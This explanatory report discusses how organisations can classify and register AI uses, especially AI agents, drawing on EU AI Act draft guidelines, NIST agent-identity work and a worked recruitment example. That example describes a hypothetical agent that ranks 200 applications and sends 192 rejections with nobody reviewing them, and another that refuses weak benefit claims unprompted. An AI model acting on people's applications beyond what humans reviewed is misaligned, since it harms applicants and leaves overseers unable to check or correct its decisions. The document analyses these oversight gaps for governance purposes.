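Once an organisation has found its uses of AI, it still needs a consistent way to describe them. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that research on AI in business should count applications rather than firms. Castellacci defines an application as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose within an organisation. A survey of firms may record only that a company uses AI, even if the company has bought one tool, built another and uses each for something different.

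The typology then asks four questions about each application:

- Is it new only to the organisation, or new to its whole market?
- Did the organisation build the AI or buy it?
- Is the aim to work more efficiently, to serve customers or the public, or to discover something new?
- Does the AI analyse structured data, interpret images and sound, or generate content?

The answers give 36 possible types. Castellacci found a real example of each in three collections of documented uses, including the US federal inventory. Only 1,140 of that inventory's 3,611 entries contained enough information to classify them on the last three questions. Of these, 72% aimed at efficiency.

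Castellacci's definition of an application would separate tasks 4 and 5, because recruitment and benefits are different business functions. The 36 types are less helpful, since they do not include risk. Under the rules Castellacci applied to the federal inventory, human resources uses count as efficiency, so ranking applicants with a bought assistant would be the same type as summarising a report with it. Benefits processing counts as serving the public, so task 5 would get a different type, but a letter telling a claimant when the office is open might get that type too.

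The typology also depends on what organisations have already written down. For example, it classifies Claude Enterprise, a general-purpose assistant for organisations, only as a bought tool for discovery, although its users could do all five tasks with it. Records of use could help divide such an entry into applications. To rank those applications by risk, the organisation would still have to add whom each one affects and what happens to its output.

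## AI agents: one instruction, many actions

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Chatbot users ask for each piece of work separately, so their prompts describe what they use it for. With an agent, one instruction can set off dozens of actions, some of which the user may never learn about. The European Commission proposes to treat agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. NIST is working on ways to give each agent an identity and link it to a person.

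### "Fill this vacancy"

Suppose the public body in the shared example replaces its assistant with an agent that can search the web, open job applications, use the calendar and send email. A recruiter attaches a job description and types "fill this vacancy". The agent then takes five steps. The numbers are invented, and the last column shows how the European Commission treats a separate tool for each step in its published examples:

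| Step | What the agent does | A separate tool for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks through a professional network and old applications, and picks 60 of 900 people | High-risk |
| Write | Invites the 60 to apply | No example |
| Rank | Scores the 200 applications that arrive | High-risk |
| Schedule | Books interviews with the top eight | Exempt |
| Reject | Emails the other 192 | No example; an email that only acknowledges an application is exempt |

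The recruiter typed three words, and the agent put eight interviews in the calendar. The agent had to choose a search rule, such as five years in a similar post, and that rule excluded 840 people. Those people don't know they were considered, and the recruiter can't tell either without reading the agent's log.

In task 4, the recruiter asked a chatbot for the best ten of forty applications and then decided what to do. Here an agent ranks the applications and sends the rejections itself, which makes some of the earlier disputes easier to settle. OpenAI's human-review condition applies to automation, and this recruiter can't argue that nothing was automated. Under the US high-impact test, an official who hasn't opened the applications can't claim to have reviewed them independently. Anthropic's policy requires a review before anyone acts on a ranking, so an agent that sends rejections without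 one would breach it.

The use is harder to identify in advance because the agent may take different steps when the recruiter types the same words for the next vacancy. It might take steps that an assessment based on the first vacancy would not have covered, such as advertising the job only to selected users of a social network, or checking applicants' finances and online activity. The European Commission treats tools for either purpose as high-risk, and says that the background checks cannot be exempt because they profile people.

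### When nobody states the risky purpose

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the AI Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent's risk class depends largely on its intended purpose, and it is hard to predict how people will use a general-purpose agent. The Act's main duties could therefore fail to apply to an agent that seriously affects people.

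Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to three assumptions behind the Act: that a system has clear boundaries when an organisation deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each participant has a distinct role. The vacancy agent fits none of these assumptions well. It could do any office work, so it was not limited to recruitment. Its risks grew when the IT department connected it to email, because it could then reject people as well as rank them. The company that made the model, the company that built the agent, the IT department and the recruiter all contributed to the 192 rejections.

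They say the European Commission's draft guidelines offer "much-needed clarity" on intended purpose, because a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by leaving the purpose open. That would cover an agent that handles vacancies but is sold for "any office task". The guidelines help less if the provider has carefully excluded recruitment and benefit decisions. A recruiter who breaks such an exclusion with a chatbot at least knows they are asking for a ranking. But if a manager tells an agent to "clear the backlog of claims by March", and the agent sorts the claims by likely outcome and refuses the weakest, neither the provider nor the manager has named a high-risk use.

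Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose may become its provider, and here it is hard to say who changed it. The public body is the most plausible candidate, because it gave the agent access to the claims and the power to act on them. But access to a database does not necessarily give a system a new purpose.

Leaving everything to the company that made the model would not work either. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the company cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The people who can see those risks usually know less about the model, so they need information from the company and have to keep managing the risks after deployment.

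An experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine illustrates how much the workplace matters. In Anthropic's office, it first lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. It did much better there with newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote about models from 2025, and current ones would probably avoid these mistakes. But the system had the same job in both offices, so a good result in one was a poor guide to the other. Manipulation may be a bigger problem when an agent deals with job applicants, who have a stronger reason to attempt it than colleagues buying snacks.

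Agents are also hard to test. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy depends on a standard for judging outputs right or wrong, and many of the tasks people give agents have none. A public body could compare the agent's ranking with those of experienced recruiters, but this would not show whether the agent had approached the right people, or whether it should have sent rejections before anyone had checked the ranking.

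### Several agents, one high-risk system

A company might divide the vacancy work among four agents that search, rank, schedule interviews and write emails. The European Commission would assess them together, as it does the modules of a split product. Under paragraph 75 of its draft on Annex III, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". The same applies to agents whose linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

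The four agents would therefore count as one high-risk system, including the search agent, even though it only collects names. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a post on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, gives a similar example in which agents provide data to a system that makes the decisions.

Clerical agents can still be exempt under paragraph 76 if they are "genuinely separable" from the rest and do not materially influence the decision. An agent that receives eight names and finds eight free hours in the calendar would probably qualify. If it also replaced applicants who couldn't come on a Tuesday with the next people on the list, it would be helping to select applicants.

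This rule is sensible because applicants are affected in the same way whether one agent rejects them or four do. But it relies on the word "intended". It works when a company has designed four agents to recruit staff together. It is less clear how the rule applies when a general-purpose agent finds a ranking agent by itself and passes applications to it, because nobody configured that combination for recruitment.

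These paragraphs of the draft also do not specify who the provider is when the agents come from different companies. If the public body connected the agents itself, it may well be the provider of the combined system. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 may settle this.

### Giving each agent an identity

The 2025 US inventory has an "agentic AI" category, which shows what kind of technology an entry involves but does not change what counts as a single use case. An agency that lists the vacancy agent still has to decide whether the agent's five steps are one scenario or several.

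NIST's planned security overlays treat single agents and groups of agents as separate use cases, so dividing the vacancy work among four agents would move it from the single-agent use case to the multi-agent one. The division would not change the work's class under the European Commission's draft. NIST's distinction is useful for security because each connection between agents gives an attacker another way in, but it does not help identify who might lose a job.

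Most of NIST's recent work on agents concerns identity and security. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme to develop standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the programme's three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

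The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. An organisation's computer systems would be able to tell agents from people, limit what each agent may do, link it to the user who delegated the work, and log its actions under its own identity.

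A public body could build a register on this basis. The entry for the vacancy agent would give its identifier, the recruiter it acts for, its owner, and its permissions to read applications, use the calendar and send email. The public body would have to add the owner, because Booth and colleagues link an agent to a user, who may be a different person. The entry needs an owner as well as a user because a recruiter who typed a three-word instruction can't answer for how the agent works all year.

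NIST asked the public several questions whose answers would determine how many entries such a register has, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. A body that uses an agent to fill 500 vacancies a year would have one entry if the agent's identity is fixed, but 500 if it gets a new identity for each vacancy, even though the software and the work are the same.

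Giving an agent only the access it needs is also hard when, as with the general-purpose assistant, nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. An IT department that can't list the agent's uses won't know which permissions to grant, and will be tempted to let the agent open everything the recruiter can.

The proposal covers a narrower range of tools than an AI inventory would. It excludes ordinary chatbots and systems that only retrieve documents to answer a question, so the assistant that ranked forty applications in task 4 would not get an identity. The first of the project's three possible use cases is agents for staff efficiency, and its examples include "managing calendars" and "generating decision recommendations". Scheduling interviews and recommending whom to reject could therefore fall under the same use case.

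The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The agency has also begun a blog series on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. All this work is preparatory, so a public body that wants a register of agents now has to design most of it itself.

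Even so, good agent logs would fill a gap in chatbot records, because they can include the action that follows an answer. If the log shows that the agent ranked 200 applications at 10:02 and sent 192 rejections at 10:03, and that nobody opened a file in between, then no human reviewed the decisions. But a log that records only "192 emails sent" would not show that they were rejections. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions, which matters for working out what an agent was used for.

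### Agent, workflow, permission or decision

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people deploy agents in real settings. A public body could choose among at least four units for its own register:

| Unit | Who could own it | What it would miss in the vacancy example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The team that set it up, probably in IT | The ranking and rejections, if the entry only says "office support" |
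| The workflow, from job description to appointment | The head of recruitment | Steps the agent adds later, and hiring it does while pursuing some other goal |
| The permission, such as reading applications or sending email | The manager of the database or email system | The ranking, which needs no more access than a summary does |
| The final decision on whom to appoint | The manager who will supervise the new employee | The 840 people it never contacted and the 192 it rejected |

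The agent is the easiest of these to count and switch off, which makes it a good unit for security. For risks to applicants, it has the same weakness as listing an assistant as one product. It also works badly when one agent passes the ranking to another, because the first agent's entry would not show the handoff.

A workflow matches how organisations already divide responsibility. The head of recruitment knows the law on discrimination and could test the agent on last year's vacancies. The European Commission's rule on linked agents similarly groups them by the purpose they serve. But a workflow has steps set in advance, whereas an agent may choose new ones each time. The public body could restrict the agent to five approved steps in a fixed order. The agent would then be easy to assess, much like the council's CV program, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

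Permissions describe use poorly, because an agent needs the same email access to send an interview invitation as to send a rejection. Their one advantage over every other unit is that they give the organisation a point at which to require an assessment. Typing a new prompt doesn't alert anyone, but somebody has to connect an agent to the applications database. The organisation loses this opportunity if it gives the agent all of the recruiter's access on the first day.

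The appointment is the decision closest to the harm, but the agent also rules people out earlier, when it chooses whom to contact and whom to interview. If the register covered only the appointment, the manager could truthfully report that a person had made the decision, even though the agent had already removed more than a thousand others from consideration.

The most workable arrangement is probably to register the workflow under the head of recruitment, list every point where applicants drop out, and use permissions to control those points. For example, the agent could draft rejections but be unable to send them until a recruiter approves. Each rejection would then have a named approver, but a recruiter could still approve all 192 with one click, so the head of recruitment would need to check the log to see whether anyone had opened the applications first.
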